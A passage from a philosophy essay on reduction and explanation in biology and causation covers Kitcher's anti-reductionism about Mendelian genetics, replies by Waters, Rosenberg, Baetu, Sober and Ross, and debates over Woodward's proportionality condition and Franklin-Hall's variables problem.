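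Kitcher's definition of a PS-process also leaves out the fact that chromosome pairs align without bias relative to one another, though he did mention it. The explanation of the law has to include this fact. If A and B faced the same pole in 90% of dividing cells, the members of each pair would still separate, but AB and ab would each make up 45% of the gametes and the other two combinations 5% each, the same frequencies as for genes on one chromosome with r = 0.1. Adding unbiased alignment to the definition makes his account more accurate, and the account is still a macro one. But the addition also suggests a short molecular explanation, namely that the molecules which attach chromosomes to the spindle act in the same way on chromosomes from either parent. That would mention molecules without listing them, much as the peg's rigidity can be explained by the strength of its bonds. Kitcher's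 argument is more convincing against a derivation that tracks every molecule than against a short explanation of this kind.

### What molecular biology adds

Kitcher agreed that molecular biology explains many things that classical genetics could not. For example, classical geneticists took it for granted that genes replicate, but by the 1920s this had become puzzling. They knew of no other complicated molecule that replicated, and mutant genes, many of them produced with X-rays, seemed to be damaged molecules that could still replicate. The structure of DNA explained how they could. Each of its two strands serves as a template for a new partner, even if a mutation has altered the sequence.

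Another of his examples is sickle-cell anaemia. A change in one "letter" of DNA changes one amino acid in two of the four chains that make up haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. After giving up their oxygen, the altered molecules join into long fibres. The fibres make the blood cells stiff and misshapen, and these cells can block narrow vessels. People with one normal copy of the gene have enough normal haemoglobin to delay the formation of fibres, so they are usually healthy.

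Kitcher called this relation explanatory extension. A new theory extends an old one if it can derive a premise that the old theory uses in its explanations. For example, if two healthy carriers have a child, the child has a 1/4 chance of having the disease, since each parent has a 1/2 chance of passing on the altered allele. One premise of this explanation is that people with two altered copies have the disease and people with one do not, and molecular biology explains that premise. According to Kitcher, it doesn't follow that adding the fibres would improve the explanation of the 1/4 chance. He seems right, because the fibres explain why two altered copies cause the disease, not why a quarter of such children have two.

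He also thought that haemoglobin was an unusually simple case, because a blood cell can be treated here as a bag of haemoglobin. In a developing limb, a mutant gene may produce a faulty protein that changes the shape of some cells. Cells that would normally touch then don't, so signals do not pass between them and other genes never switch on. The gap between the cells therefore explains why those genes stay off. A reductionist can reply that the gap is also an arrangement of molecules. Kitcher accepted this, but argued that the genes stay off because the cells are too far apart, whatever molecular arrangement separates them.

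### Waters on uniform machinery

Kitcher's argument soon mattered outside biology. Waters (1990), in *Why the Anti-reductionist Consensus Won’t Survive the Case of Classical Mendelian Genetics*, noted that philosophers had begun to use genetics as a model for the mind. Patricia Churchland expected neuroscience to eliminate the psychology of her time, and compared this to the supposed elimination of the classical gene. Patricia Kitcher instead concluded that psychology would stay independent of lower-level sciences, just as genetics had.

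Waters thought the model was a bad one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Molecular Genetics*, he and other critics objected to the argument from pair separation on the grounds that the molecular machinery that pairs and separates chromosomes is remarkably uniform, from yeast to humans, and that no organism separates them by gravity or nuclear forces. If so, molecular biology can describe meiosis as a kind, and the process Kitcher wanted to explain lacks the variety his argument needs.

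This is a serious objection, but Kitcher can answer part of it. His claim was about everything that separates pairs, and yeast and people probably have similar machinery because they inherited it from a common ancestor. Nothing in the ratios requires it. A cell that separated its pairs just as evenly with other proteins would produce the same gametes. The answer has a cost, though. Kitcher's case then depends on machinery that could exist but as far as anyone knows doesn't, and it becomes less like the peg, which people really can make from oak or brass. (The actual variety is again an open question with neural networks that learn the same task separately.)

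Waters suggested that dominance illustrates Kitcher's idea better. An allele is dominant if an organism with one copy of it looks the same as an organism with two. In fruit flies, the allele for normal red eyes is dominant over one for purple eyes, so a fly with one of each has red eyes. When two such flies mate, on average a quarter of their offspring have purple eyes. Classical genetics treats all cases of complete dominance alike, but molecular biologists have found that several very different mechanisms produce it. If explaining means unifying, as Kitcher held, the classical account should be objectively better. Waters found this hard to accept, because it would make a shallow explanation better than a deeper one.

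Whether the molecular explanation is deeper depends on what is being explained. A quarter of the offspring have purple eyes because of the way the alleles separate and because red is dominant, whatever makes it dominant. The classical account does not explain why red is dominant. Waters's objection counts against anyone who says that the classical account is better for every purpose, but Kitcher's notion of explanatory extension allows for a molecular explanation of dominance.

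### Rosenberg on human limits

Alex Rosenberg thought Kitcher had mistaken a human limitation for a fact about biology. In *Reductionism Redux* (1997), he compared classical genetics to Newton's mechanics, which is indispensable in teaching but misleading if taken literally. One of his reasons was that molecular biology shows where Mendel's laws go wrong.

His main argument is about causes. Suppose that a group of cells blocks the spread of some molecule. Whatever the cells do, they do by means of their molecules. If those molecules already block the spread, there is nothing more for the cells to cause. For Rosenberg, an anti-reductionist can then either say that cells have causal powers beyond those of their molecules, which conflicts with the view that organisms are entirely physical, or admit that explanations in terms of cells are best only for creatures with our interests and limits.

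Rosenberg's argument works only if the best explanation is the one that reports the causes most completely. He suggests this standard, but Kitcher rejects it. Kitcher needs only the claim that an explanation of a general pattern should cite what the cases have in common, which doesn't require chromosomes to have any power that their molecules lack. Rosenberg's argument is stronger for a single event, such as what happened in one embryo, because there is no set of cases with common features to cite.

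Rosenberg supported his view with discoveries about how embryos develop. Walter Gehring's group switched on a single fruit-fly gene, *eyeless*, in parts of the body where it is normally off, and the flies grew eyes on their wings, legs and antennae. Rosenberg took such results as a sign that biologists might one day compute an embryo from the DNA, RNA and proteins in a fertilized egg. He had taken up the question of computing the embryo from the embryologist Lewis Wolpert, who thought it might be feasible only if biologists could find a description of cells that left out their detailed behaviour. Even computing an embryo might therefore need a macro-level account.

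The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Rosenberg once saw the obstacles to reduction as practical, and that he later changed his position on genetics because computers might greatly increase our capacity to understand large numbers of molecular processes. Better computers should help if the obstacle is our limited memory and patience, as Rosenberg thought, but if Kitcher is right, they would produce the derivation faster without making it explain the law any better.

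### Baetu on corrected genotypes

Tudor Baetu disagreed with both Rosenberg and Kitcher in *Mechanism schemas and the relationship between biological theories*. He pointed out against Rosenberg that classical geneticists corrected Mendel themselves when they discovered linked genes and recombination. The calculation for AB/ab, for instance, uses no molecular biology. He also argued against Kitcher that molecular details, besides answering further questions, sometimes show that a classical explanation is wrong. Baetu called this explanatory interference.

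Huntington's disease, which destroys nerve cells, is one of his examples. Classical geneticists attributed it to a single dominant allele, but by Baetu's account 5% of the people who inherited the allele never developed the disease, and the others had it with varying severity. Geneticists said the allele had "partial penetrance" and "variable expressivity", terms that name the problem without explaining it. The gene turned out to contain a short sequence that repeats fewer than 27 times in the normal version and 36 times or more in the mutated ones. Geneticists had been treating a series of alleles as one, and the number of repeats is related to how fast the nerve cells decay.

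Baetu's other main example is a group of inherited conditions that doctors have often confused because their symptoms are similar. Marfan syndrome comes from mutations in the gene for a protein outside cells, and Loeys–Dietz syndrome from mutations in genes for a receptor that responds to a growth signal. A person could inherit Marfan syndrome from one parent and Loeys–Dietz syndrome from the other. A geneticist who thought the two were one disease would conclude that this person had two copies of the same faulty allele and would pass it on to every child. But the faulty alleles belong to different genes on different chromosomes. By Mendel's second law, a quarter of the person's gametes carry neither, so a child they have with an unaffected partner has a 1/4 chance of inheriting neither condition.

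The molecular details are clearly relevant to this correction, but the geneticist still gets the corrected figure by the same classical reasoning, using better information about which alleles the person has. Baetu agrees that the classical pattern of explanation survives, and he points out that biologists have no interest in restating "meiotic segregation" or "recombination" in molecular terms. His examples therefore refute the claim that molecular details never improve classical explanations, but they do not show that following the molecules through meiosis would better explain why a quarter of the gametes carry neither allele.

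### Recombination and a mouse allele

Recombination complicates Kitcher's argument because pair separation alone can't explain it. If chromosomes only separated, an AB/ab parent would produce only AB and ab gametes. The parent also produces Ab and aB gametes because chromosomes exchange segments. This account still refers only to chromosomes, and given r = 0.1 it explains without any chemistry why AB and ab each make up 45% of the gametes and Ab and aB each make up 5%.

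The genes' closeness only partly explains why r is 0.1, because the rate also depends on how often exchanges start between them. As Baetu describes the process, a protein called Spo11 helps to break both strands of the DNA, and strands from the two chromosomes then join in a crossed structure called a Holliday junction. If two strains of a plant had the same genes at the same distances but different values of r, distance alone could not explain the difference, and one would have to find out what made the breaks more frequent in one strain. Waters argued that knowing the molecular mechanism of these exchanges must add something to our understanding of inheritance. Baetu found this too general to show that such knowledge improves any classical explanation. It would, however, improve the explanation of a difference in r between two such strains.

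The exception Kitcher mentions in a footnote is a harder test. Male house mice that carry one copy of the t-allele and one normal copy pass on the t-allele in 95% of their sperm instead of half. Geneticists call this meiotic drive. If such a mouse also has alleles B and b on another chromosome pair, and these are inherited normally, then 47.5% of its sperm carry t and B, 47.5% carry t and b, and the two combinations with the normal allele make up 2.5% each. The genes are still independent, since B is as common in sperm with t as in sperm with the normal allele, but the four combinations are far from equally common.

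Biased alignment on the spindle can't produce this result, because all four cells from each meiosis in a male normally become sperm, and two of them get the t-allele whichever way the chromosome pair was facing. So if the chromosomes separated normally, half the sperm started out with t. For loss of sperm alone to raise that share to 95%, about 47 of every 50 sperm with the normal allele would have to die or stop working. Alternatively, something could convert normal alleles into t-alleles. The chromosome account helps narrow down where to look, but it can't explain how the t-allele gains its advantage, or why other alleles at the same place on the chromosome do not. The chromosomes can pair and separate in the same way whichever allele they carry, so the explanation has to come from what the alleles do in the cell.

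## Whether too much detail makes an account fail to explain

Putnam and Kitcher complained that a micro-derivation buries an explanation under irrelevant detail. Sober replied in 1999 that there is a "difference between explaining too much and not explaining at all". He used this distinction to defend two reductionist claims. The first is that physics can in principle explain every individual event that a higher-level science can explain, a claim Putnam meant his peg example to refute. The second is that the laws of lower-level sciences can explain the laws of higher-level ones, which Jerry Fodor had denied.

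### The green peg

If the peg is green, its colour does not explain why it goes through the square hole and not the round one. The colour is as irrelevant as the dissolving spell was to the salt. But Sober points out that the particles do affect where the peg goes, even if Putnam finds them boring.

One test for causes seems to put the particles and the colour in the same position, though. Both of these statements are true:

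- If the particles had been different but the peg and the holes had kept their dimensions, the peg would still have gone through only the square hole.
- If the peg had not been green but the peg and the holes had kept their dimensions, the peg would still have gone through only the square hole.

If a cause must be something without which the effect would not have happened, neither the particles nor the colour seems to have caused the result.

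Sober answers by asking whether the dimensions would do any better on this test. We would have to change the dimensions while keeping all the particles as they are, which is impossible because a peg with the same particles in the same places has the same size. Many people don't know what to say about such a case. The standard theory of "if" statements about unreal situations, from Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, counts every statement with an impossible "if" clause as true. On that theory, it is true both that the peg would still have gone through only the square hole and that it would not have. So the test can't show that the dimensions are a cause and the particles are not.

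It also treats the particles and the colour alike only because it keeps the dimensions the same. If the dimensions could vary, repainting the peg would still change nothing, but rearranging its particles could produce a smaller peg that fits both holes. The particles therefore matter, but only because they determine the peg's shape, size and rigidity. Given those, further differences among the particles do not affect the result. This is conditional irrelevance, and it is the part of Putnam's complaint that the comparison with the green peg does not refute.

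Sober also argues that Putnam's reasoning would rule out too many explanations. A spark might start a fire that destroys a barn. A lamp could have started the same fire, so by Putnam's reasoning the spark is a terrible explanation of the loss or no explanation at all. Yet tracing a loss to its origin is an ordinary way to explain it.

### Depth, breadth and taste

Sober agrees with Putnam that the geometrical account is more general, since it gives a unified explanation for oak and brass pegs, but he denies that this makes it objectively better. He says many scientists would find it more illuminating to learn how different causes lead to the same effect. In his view, science aims for both depth and breadth, and no objective rule ranks one above the other, so preferring the unified account is a matter of taste.

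Scientists count it in a theory's favour when it unifies different phenomena, which seems at first to conflict with this claim. Sober replies that unity matters to whether we should accept a theory, because when a unified theory and a disunified one fit the data about equally well, the unified one will often predict new data more accurately. But Putnam and his opponents already accept both the geometry and the particle description of the peg, so they don't need evidence for either.

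Sober suspects that the argument from multiple realizability owes much of its influence to a related confusion, the worry that if a finished physics could explain everything, we would no longer have a reason to believe psychology or biology. We compare explanations to choose between rival hypotheses, but a description of a person's beliefs need not be a rival to a description of her neurons. If there is good evidence for both, we don't have to give up either one just because the other could explain her behaviour.

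Sober's argument shows that neither depth nor breadth always makes an explanation better, but it doesn't show that the choice between them is a matter of taste once someone has asked a particular question. If she asks why the oak and brass pegs behave alike, an account of what they have in common answers the question, and separate lists of their particles don't. Her interests may explain why she asked that question, but they don't determine which account answers it.

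Potochnik (2010), in *Levels of Explanation Reconceived*, argues that the value of generality depends on the explanation's purpose. A general account directs attention to the few factors it mentions and implies that the others are unimportant, which helps only if they are unimportant for that purpose. She gives the example of a list of everything that could have made a room dark, which is too general to be useful.

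Potochnik also questions whether a macro account is usually just a micro account with the details removed. In Garfinkel's example of the rabbit, the density of foxes depends on where all the foxes are, so an account of how one fox caught one rabbit doesn't include that density. Similarly, in evolutionary biology, a single model of costs and benefits can explain when animals of many species start to reproduce, although different genes are involved. A single genetic model can explain how a trait that depends on two genes spreads, whatever makes the trait useful. Each model covers cases that the other does not, so a biologist choosing between them is deciding more than how much detail to include.

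*Should Explanations Omit the Details?* proposes a way for an explanation to be both detailed and general. It divides an explanation into a base, which gives the particular facts, and a link, which connects them to the outcome. Suppose a conductor is annoyed because Bob coughed, though anyone's cough would have annoyed him. The base should be "Bob coughed", which is more informative than "someone coughed". The link should be "if someone coughs, the conductor is annoyed", which is more informative than "if Bob coughs, the conductor is annoyed" because it covers everyone else too. For the peg, the base would describe the particles and the link would be the rule about shapes and sizes.

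This resembles Sober's suggestion that an ideally complete explanation might include the macro story, the micro story and the connection between them. But "Bob coughed while wearing a green tie" is even more informative, and the tie has nothing to do with the conductor's annoyance. The proposal explicitly gives relevance no role, so it seems to count mentioning the tie, or the colour of the peg, as an improvement. Informativeness therefore can't be the only standard.

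### Two carcinogens

Sober's best example involves probability. Suppose that cigarette smoke always contains one of two carcinogens, A₁ or A₂, and that neither is found anywhere else. The risk of lung cancer for smokers as a group is then

Pr(cancer | smoking) = Pr(cancer | A₁) × Pr(A₁ | smoking) + Pr(cancer | A₂) × Pr(A₂ | smoking)

Sober gives no numbers, so here are some invented ones. Let the risk be 0.20 with A₁ and 0.05 with A₂, and let half of smokers inhale each. The risk for smokers as a group is

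0.20 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.125

The 0.125 is a correct average, but anyone who knows which carcinogen a smoker inhaled can estimate her risk better. If it was A₁, her risk was 0.20, four times what it would have been with A₂. Sober points out that the two carcinogens may also tend to cause different types of tumour that respond to different treatments. The fact that she smoked does explain why she has cancer, but the fact that she inhaled A₁ explains more.

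The average can also change without any change in the carcinogens or the people. If four-fifths of smokers inhaled A₂, the average would be 0.20 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.08. Sober doubts that such an average expresses a law if laws must hold at all times.

But the carcinogen a smoker inhales affects her risk, and knowing only that she smokes leaves open which one it is. The peg is different, because once we know that it is rigid and what its dimensions are, its material doesn't affect which hole it goes through. Sober argues that if the physical facts at a time determine all the other facts at that time, a complete physical description also fixes the probabilities of later events, and adding higher-level facts changes none of them. Higher-level descriptions usually don't fix these probabilities, but the peg's geometry does, at least for the question of which hole it goes through. The carcinogens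 therefore show only that micro details can improve an explanation.

### Fodor on disjunctive laws

Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, discussed laws, using the example of Gresham's law in economics, roughly that bad money drives out good. People can pay with strings of shell beads, dollar bills or a signed cheque. Fodor accepted that each payment is a physical event and falls under the laws of physics. But he thought a physical description covering all payments would be "wildly disjunctive", a long list of unrelated alternatives joined by "or".

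A reductionist might derive a higher-level law from such a list. Suppose that P, a higher-level property, has two realizers, A₁ and A₂, and that Q has two realizers, B₁ and B₂. The derivation would be

A₁ leads to B₁, and A₂ leads to B₂ (lower-level laws)  
so A₁ or A₂ leads to B₁ or B₂  
something has P if and only if it has A₁ or A₂  
something has Q if and only if it has B₁ or B₂  
therefore P leads to Q

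Fodor accepted the logic as valid but denied that the second line is a law. For example, it is a law that sunlight makes green plants produce carbohydrates, and a law that friction causes heat. But he didn't think it was a law that either sunlight on green plants or friction causes either carbohydrates or heat. The bridge principles aren't laws either, for the same reason. According to Sober, Fodor thought the derivation therefore could not explain why "P leads to Q" is a law rather than merely true.

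Sober was not convinced. If the premises have to be true given the laws of nature, so does the conclusion, and he said the derivation made the higher-level law less mysterious to him. He added that some ordinary laws look like lists. At a certain pressure, water boils above 100 °C, that is, at 101 °C, at 102 °C and so on. If "above 100 °C" is an acceptable way to sum up those alternatives, it isn't clear why a reductionist can't use one word for "A₁ or A₂". One could answer that water boils by the same kind of process at all these temperatures, while A₁ and A₂ may work quite differently. Sober accepted the difference but didn't see why it should prevent a list from appearing in a law.

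Fodor admitted that nobody had to agree with him. He thought of the natural kinds of a science, the categories it uses to sort the world, as those that appear in its laws. If laws could contain arbitrary lists of alternatives, he would need another account of kinds, and he didn't have one. Sober replied that this makes such disjunctive laws inconvenient to accept, but doesn't show that there aren't any.

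Sober seems right that the word "or" need not stop the derivation from explaining why P always leads to Q. But the derivation doesn't explain why realizers as different as A₁ and A₂ both lead to Q. He notes that the claim that only higher-level sciences "capture patterns" is about what a science can describe, not what it can explain. But what payments in shells and payments by cheque have in common helps explain why they follow the same pattern.

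Gresham's law describes a whole economy, but its explanation is at a lower level, that of what individual people do. If a worn silver coin and a heavier one buy the same amount, people with both have a reason to spend the worn one and keep the heavier one. The same reasoning applies to any two kinds of money that buy the same amount when one is worth more to keep, so the explanation doesn't need to list what money is physically made of.

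Even so, Fodor thought lower-level sciences should explain the different mechanisms by which events come to follow a higher-level law, as well as the exceptions to it. Physiology, for instance, might explain why someone didn't behave as a psychological law predicts.

The argument also matters less if few higher-level properties have very different realizers. In *The Autonomy of Psychology and Beyond*, Polger and Shapiro argue that such cases are relatively uncommon in nature and that the evidence for them in psychology is weak. They think psychology can instead justify its place by finding causes that make a difference to behaviour, whether or not its categories have many realizers.

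### Ross on explaining too little

Ross (2020), in *Multiple Realizability from a Causal Perspective*, also uses difference-making to answer Sober. On this view, X causes Y if an intervention on X would change Y, where an intervention is a change to X that can affect Y only through X. Ross agrees with Sober that both smoking and the particular carcinogen caused one smoker's cancer. But multiple realizability is about differences between cases, and Ross thinks Sober went wrong by considering only one case at a time.

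Ross argues that when the question is why lung cancer occurs in a whole population, citing only A₁ explains too little, because it leaves out everyone whose cancer came from A₂. Smoking covers all of these cases, and if nobody smoked, nobody in the example would get lung cancer. She concludes that smoking is objectively the better explanation. She connects this with proportionality, the requirement that a cause be described with the detail that makes a difference to the effect and no more.

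The invented numbers from before partly support her. Of 1,000 people, 400 smoke, 200 inhaling A₁ and 200 inhaling A₂. On average, 40 people will get cancer from A₁ and 10 from A₂. Removing A₁ from cigarettes without replacing it with something harmful would prevent 40 cases, while ending smoking altogether would prevent all 50.

Ross also relates a cause's scope to a common statistical measure, the share of the variation in an outcome that a factor accounts for. In this example, whether people smoke accounts for about 8% of the variation in who gets cancer, and whether they inhale A₁ accounts for about 12%, because people who inhale A₂ have a risk closer to that of non-smokers than to that of people who inhale A₁. Ross's own example assumes that each carcinogen is enough by itself to cause cancer. Smoking would then account for all of the variation and A₁ for only 37.5%. So having several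 realizers doesn't guarantee that the macro cause accounts for more of the variation, which also depends on how similar the realizers' effects are.

A reductionist could also cite both carcinogens, which would cover all 50 cases. Ross objects that scientists rarely explain diseases by listing every cause, and usually look for one that all cases share. For retinitis pigmentosa, an inherited eye disease, the list would contain between 75 and 300 mutations. She also thinks that it is unclear what it would mean to intervene on "A₁ or A₂", and that a list does not explain why different causes have the same effect.

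The length of the list is only a practical problem, and Sober would say that it just tells people more than they want to hear. Intervening on "A₁ or A₂" also isn't much less clear than intervening on smoking, since taking up smoking would raise people's risk by different amounts depending on which carcinogen they inhaled. Ross's point about why different causes have the same effect is more serious. But citing smoking doesn't fully answer it either, because the presence of both chemicals in cigarettes doesn't explain why each causes cancer. If both damaged the same gene, that molecular fact would help explain it.

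Ross discusses diseases in which researchers have looked for such a shared step. The many mutations behind retinitis pigmentosa all lead to the death of light-sensitive cells in the retina, and the various causes of Parkinson's disease seem to lead to the death of neurons that produce dopamine. The shared step could also be a biochemical product or a brain circuit. Ross therefore thinks that the best level for explaining a general pattern depends on where the shared cause is, so higher-level explanations aren't always better. This seems right, and it means that finding the best level of detail takes research.

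### Program explanation

Jackson and Pettit (*In Defense of Explanatory Ecumenism*, 1992) reject the assumption that a more fine-grained explanation is always better, other things being equal. They argue that accounts at different levels can both explain the same event. One of their examples is a sealed glass flask that cracks when someone heats the water in it. One explanation is that a particular molecule hit the glass hard enough to crack it. Another is that the water was boiling.

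When water boils in a sealed flask, some molecule is practically certain to hit the glass hard enough to crack it, though the boiling itself does not hit the glass. Jackson and Pettit call an explanation that cites the boiling a program explanation, because a computer program likewise ensures that certain things happen while the hardware does the physical work.

As with the fox and the rabbit, each explanation gives information that the other lacks. The boiling shows that another molecule would probably have cracked the flask if this one had missed, but not which molecule actually cracked it.

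Program explanation also answers Alex Rosenberg's argument that cells can explain nothing in their own right unless they have causal powers beyond those of their molecules. A group of cells could explain why a signal failed to spread by ensuring that some molecules or other would block it, even if the molecules did all the blocking. The cell-level account would then contain a truth about the embryo, so its value would not depend only on our limited memory or patience.

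The position is weaker against a complete micro-derivation than against an account of one molecule. Someone with a description of all the water molecules could remove the one that cracked the flask and calculate what would happen next. The full description therefore provides the information about boiling, but only with further calculation. This favours Sober on why a single flask cracked, but not on why sealed flasks generally crack when the water in them boils.

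### Single events and regularities

A micro-derivation can explain a single event, contrary to the strongest claim, that it doesn't explain at all. A derivation of why one peg stopped at the round hole describes the things that stopped it, and Putnam's argument doesn't show that they are irrelevant in the way the peg's colour is. The more moderate claim, that a micro-derivation explains less well, is true only for some questions. The geometry better shows which changes to the peg would have let it through, but the carcinogen that one smoker inhaled can explain her cancer better than the fact that she smoked.

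For regularities, the strongest claim, that too much detail makes an account fail to explain, is true in a limited form. Separate derivations for every case don't explain why the cases turn out alike unless they also identify what the cases have in common. Pegs made of different materials have macro properties in common, their shape and rigidity. But if two carcinogens cause cancer by damaging the same gene, the common feature is molecular, and the more detailed account explains the pattern.

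## Matching the detail of a cause to its effect

In 1992, Stephen Yablo described a pigeon trained to peck at targets of any shade of red and at no other colour. The pigeon is shown a scarlet target and pecks. It seems true both that it pecked because the target was scarlet and that it pecked because the target was red, but "red" seems better, since a crimson target would have had the same effect. Yablo used the example to argue that causes should be proportional to their effects, with enough detail to account for the effect and no more. Other philosophers have tried to turn his idea into an exact standard. If they succeeded, preferring the peg's geometry to a list of its particles would not be a matter of taste, contrary to Sober's view.

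Yablo's own test is to consider what would have happened if one property had been present without the other. If the target had been red without being scarlet, the pigeon would still have pecked, so "scarlet" is more detailed than necessary to account for the pecking. If the target had been brightly coloured without being red, the pigeon might well not have pecked, so "brightly coloured" is not detailed enough.

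### Woodward's condition

The best-known version of the standard belongs to Woodward's interventionist account of explanation, which Ross also used against Sober. On this account, causes and effects are variables, which can be anything with at least two possible values. Intervening on a cause must change the effect in some background circumstances, but not necessarily in all. To explain an event, one gives the actual value of a cause and a true generalization about how the effect depends on it. Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, gives the example of Andrew, who sneezes in direct sunlight. To explain one of his sneezes, one says that he was in the sun and that moving him into the shade would have prevented it. An explanation is better if it answers more questions about what would have happened if things had been different.

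This is an easy test to pass, and both "scarlet" and "red" pass it. Woodward therefore added a condition of proportionality. Interventions on the cause should change the effect in a systematic pattern, and an explanation is more proportional the closer it comes to this ideal:

- (a) It gives accurate information about the conditions under which the effect would take each of its alternative states.
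- (b) It gives only that information, so it does not distinguish between states of the cause that lead to the same effect.

Applying the condition requires knowing the alternative to the actual cause, which "because the target was scarlet" does not specify. The table shows four ways to fill in the alternatives.

| Cause variable | Possible values | Does it meet the condition? |
|---|---|---|
| Red or not | red, any other colour | Yes |
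| Scarlet or not | scarlet, any other colour | Not (a): it wrongly implies that a crimson target would not make the pigeon peck |
| Exact shade | one value for every shade | Not (b): changing scarlet to crimson makes no difference |
| Scarlet or cyan | scarlet, cyan | Yes |

### Franklin-Hall's variables problem

The last row gives Franklin-Hall's objection. Cyan is a greenish blue, and the pigeon doesn't peck at it. If scarlet and cyan are the only values of the cause, each goes with exactly one value of the effect. So the condition, read literally, does not distinguish between "scarlet rather than cyan" and "red rather than some other colour".

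The same trick works for almost any event. We can define a variable with two values, the exact state that led to the event and another exact state that would have prevented it. For the peg, these could be the position of every particle in the wooden cube and the position of every particle in one particular dowel that would have gone through the round hole. This variable meets both clauses, so the condition gives Putnam no reason to prefer the geometric explanation.

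Defenders of proportionality would probably object that a good cause variable has to cover all the possibilities, and "scarlet or cyan" leaves out nearly every colour. Franklin-Hall calls this demand exhaustivity, and thinks Woodward had something like it in mind. But suppose the pigeon would also have pecked if someone had given it food, tickled its chin or electrically stimulated its cerebellum. The most exhaustive cause variable then has two values: "a red target, or food, or tickling, or stimulation" and "none of these". This variable also meets both clauses, so by the combined standard it gives a better explanation than "red".

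Yet it gives almost no information. Someone who hears that the pigeon pecked for one of those four reasons doesn't even know whether there was a target. Franklin-Hall calls this problem "explanatory hypoxia", comparing an overly abstract explanation to thin air at high altitude. Real examples would have the same problem. An ecologist might explain why an area has so few rabbits by citing a rise in the number of foxes. To satisfy exhaustivity, she would have to say that there were more foxes, or a flood, or hunters, or rabbit influenza, or an earthquake that collapsed the burrows, and so on.

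Woodward also values stability, which seems to conflict with exhaustivity. A causal relation is more stable if it depends on fewer background conditions. The red target makes the pigeon peck only if there is enough light and the nerves from its eyes are intact. Food may do so only if moving air carries the smell. The long list of causes depends on the background conditions for every item on it, so it is less stable than "red" alone. One might hope that the best balance between exhaustivity and stability lies in the middle.

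Franklin-Hall answers that one can put the background conditions into the cause. The new variable is "a red target with enough light and intact nerves, or food with moving air, or…", and so on through every complete set of circumstances in which the pigeon would peck. This variable is exhaustive, and it is perfectly stable because no background conditions are left to disturb the relation. It meets both of Woodward's clauses, so they don't have to be weighed against each other. But it tells us only that the pigeon was in one of the situations in which it pecks. Molière mocked a doctor who explained that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. Franklin-Hall remarks that, by the interventionist standard, the doctor's explanation was faulty partly because it contained too much information.

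### Which variables to allow

Franklin-Hall concludes that interventionists need a limit on which variables an explanation may use, and considers two kinds. One requires variables to stand for what David Lewis calls natural properties, which mark real divisions in the world. The other appeals to human interests. John Campbell, for example, prefers variables that people can already control, and it is much easier to change someone's behaviour by talking to her than by adjusting her neurons.

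Naturalness doesn't always give the right answer, though. *Proportionality in Causation, Part II*, a survey of the debate, describes a pigeon trained to peck at both red and yellow. Suppose physicists discover that all red and yellow objects, and no others, reflect a special kind of photon, which pigeons can't distinguish from other photons. "Red or yellow" would then be a more natural property than anyone had thought, but it would explain why the pigeon pecked at a red target no better than before.

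Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, argues that interventionists need no such limit. The Goldilocks problem, a name Blanchard takes from Brian Weatherson, is to say why people prefer explanations that are neither too detailed nor too abstract. Blanchard starts from the interventionist view that an explanation should identify changes that would have altered the outcome. Changing the target to cyan is one way of changing it to a colour other than red. "Red rather than some other colour" therefore covers everything that "scarlet rather than cyan" covers, as well as what would have happened with green or crimson.

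The long list doesn't improve on "red" in the same way. The list implies that the pigeon would not have pecked if there had been no red target, food, tickling or stimulation. "Red" implies that changing the target's colour alone would have prevented the pecking. The list doesn't imply this, because it leaves open that the pigeon pecked because someone tickled it. Each explanation includes something the other leaves out, so a person can prefer "red" to "scarlet rather than cyan" without having to prefer the list to "red". This blocks Franklin-Hall's conclusion but doesn't show that "red" is better. To show that, Blanchard adds that "red" identifies the particular factor that someone could have changed to prevent the pecking.

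This is convincing for one peck at one target, but Blanchard accepts that the list would be a good answer to the general question of why pigeons peck. That fits the earlier finding that explaining an event and explaining a regularity can require different amounts of detail.

Blanchard's reasoning also covers general causes that aren't obviously lists. In the survey's example, Socrates died because he drank hemlock. "He drank some poison" is more general but no better, and Blanchard can explain this because it leaves open whether taking away the hemlock alone would have saved him. According to the survey, however, Blanchard's criterion may count many ordinary causes as mere lists. Garfinkel's foxes could be an example. There are foxes in a field if this fox is there, or that one, or a third, and someone could remove any of them and leave the others. Blanchard would need to explain why "there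 are foxes in the field" is nevertheless a better cause than "some poison".

Woodward himself replies that Franklin-Hall's list combines several variables that should stay separate. An experimenter can change the target's colour and tickle the pigeon independently of each other. A blindfold would block the effect of the red target but not of the tickling. Representing these facts requires separate variables for colour, food, tickling and stimulation rather than a single combined one. Shades of red, by contrast, can be values of one variable, because the same patch can't be scarlet and crimson at once. The survey finds this reply incomplete without a precise account of what makes two causal pathways, or two interventions, distinct.

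Fang and Zhang found a reply in causal feature learning, a method from machine learning. Its developers wanted to find which features of an image, among all its pixel values, affect some behaviour, such as the red traffic light that makes a self-driving car stop. The method groups together all the possible detailed states that would have the same effect if someone brought them about. In the pigeon's case, it divides the hues of a colour wheel into red and everything else. "Make the target red" is ambiguous, since one could use scarlet or crimson, but the effect is the same either way. The same ambiguity arises in causal abstraction, a way of comparing a coarse model with a neural network. For Fang and Zhang, the proportional cause is the coarsest grouping in which every group has one definite effect. They also argue that "a red target makes the pigeon peck" is more informative than "a scarlet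 target makes the pigeon peck", because the first statement implies the second but the second does not imply the first.

This gives a clear reason to prefer "red" to "scarlet rather than cyan". But someone has to choose the range of states before the method can group them. If the states are hues, the coarsest grouping is "red" and "not red". If they also include food, tickling and stimulation, it is Franklin-Hall's list again. The range has to come from the question being asked, such as what it was about the target that made the pigeon peck.

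### Conditional irrelevance

In 2018 Woodward replaced the condition of proportionality with a new version that compares causal explanations of the same effect, all of which pass the basic interventionist test. Other things being equal, it favours explanations that more fully show how the effect depends on its causes. It still favours "red" over "scarlet rather than cyan", because the latter leaves out most colours.

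The new version drops clause (b), the ban on distinctions that make no difference. Lawrence Shapiro and Sober had shown that the ban was too strict. Suppose that Y is 6 when X is 3 and also when X is 22. Under clause (b), it would be a mistake to explain why Y is 6 by saying that X is 3, which is absurd. But without the clause, the target's exact shade explains the pigeon's response as well as its colour does, provided that a rule gives the response to every shade. Proportionality now permits using the coarser variable but no longer requires it.

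Woodward bases this permission on conditional irrelevance. Micro variables are irrelevant to an effect, conditional on certain macro variables, if three things are true:

1. Some interventions on the macro variables would change the effect.
2. Some interventions on the micro variables would change the effect.
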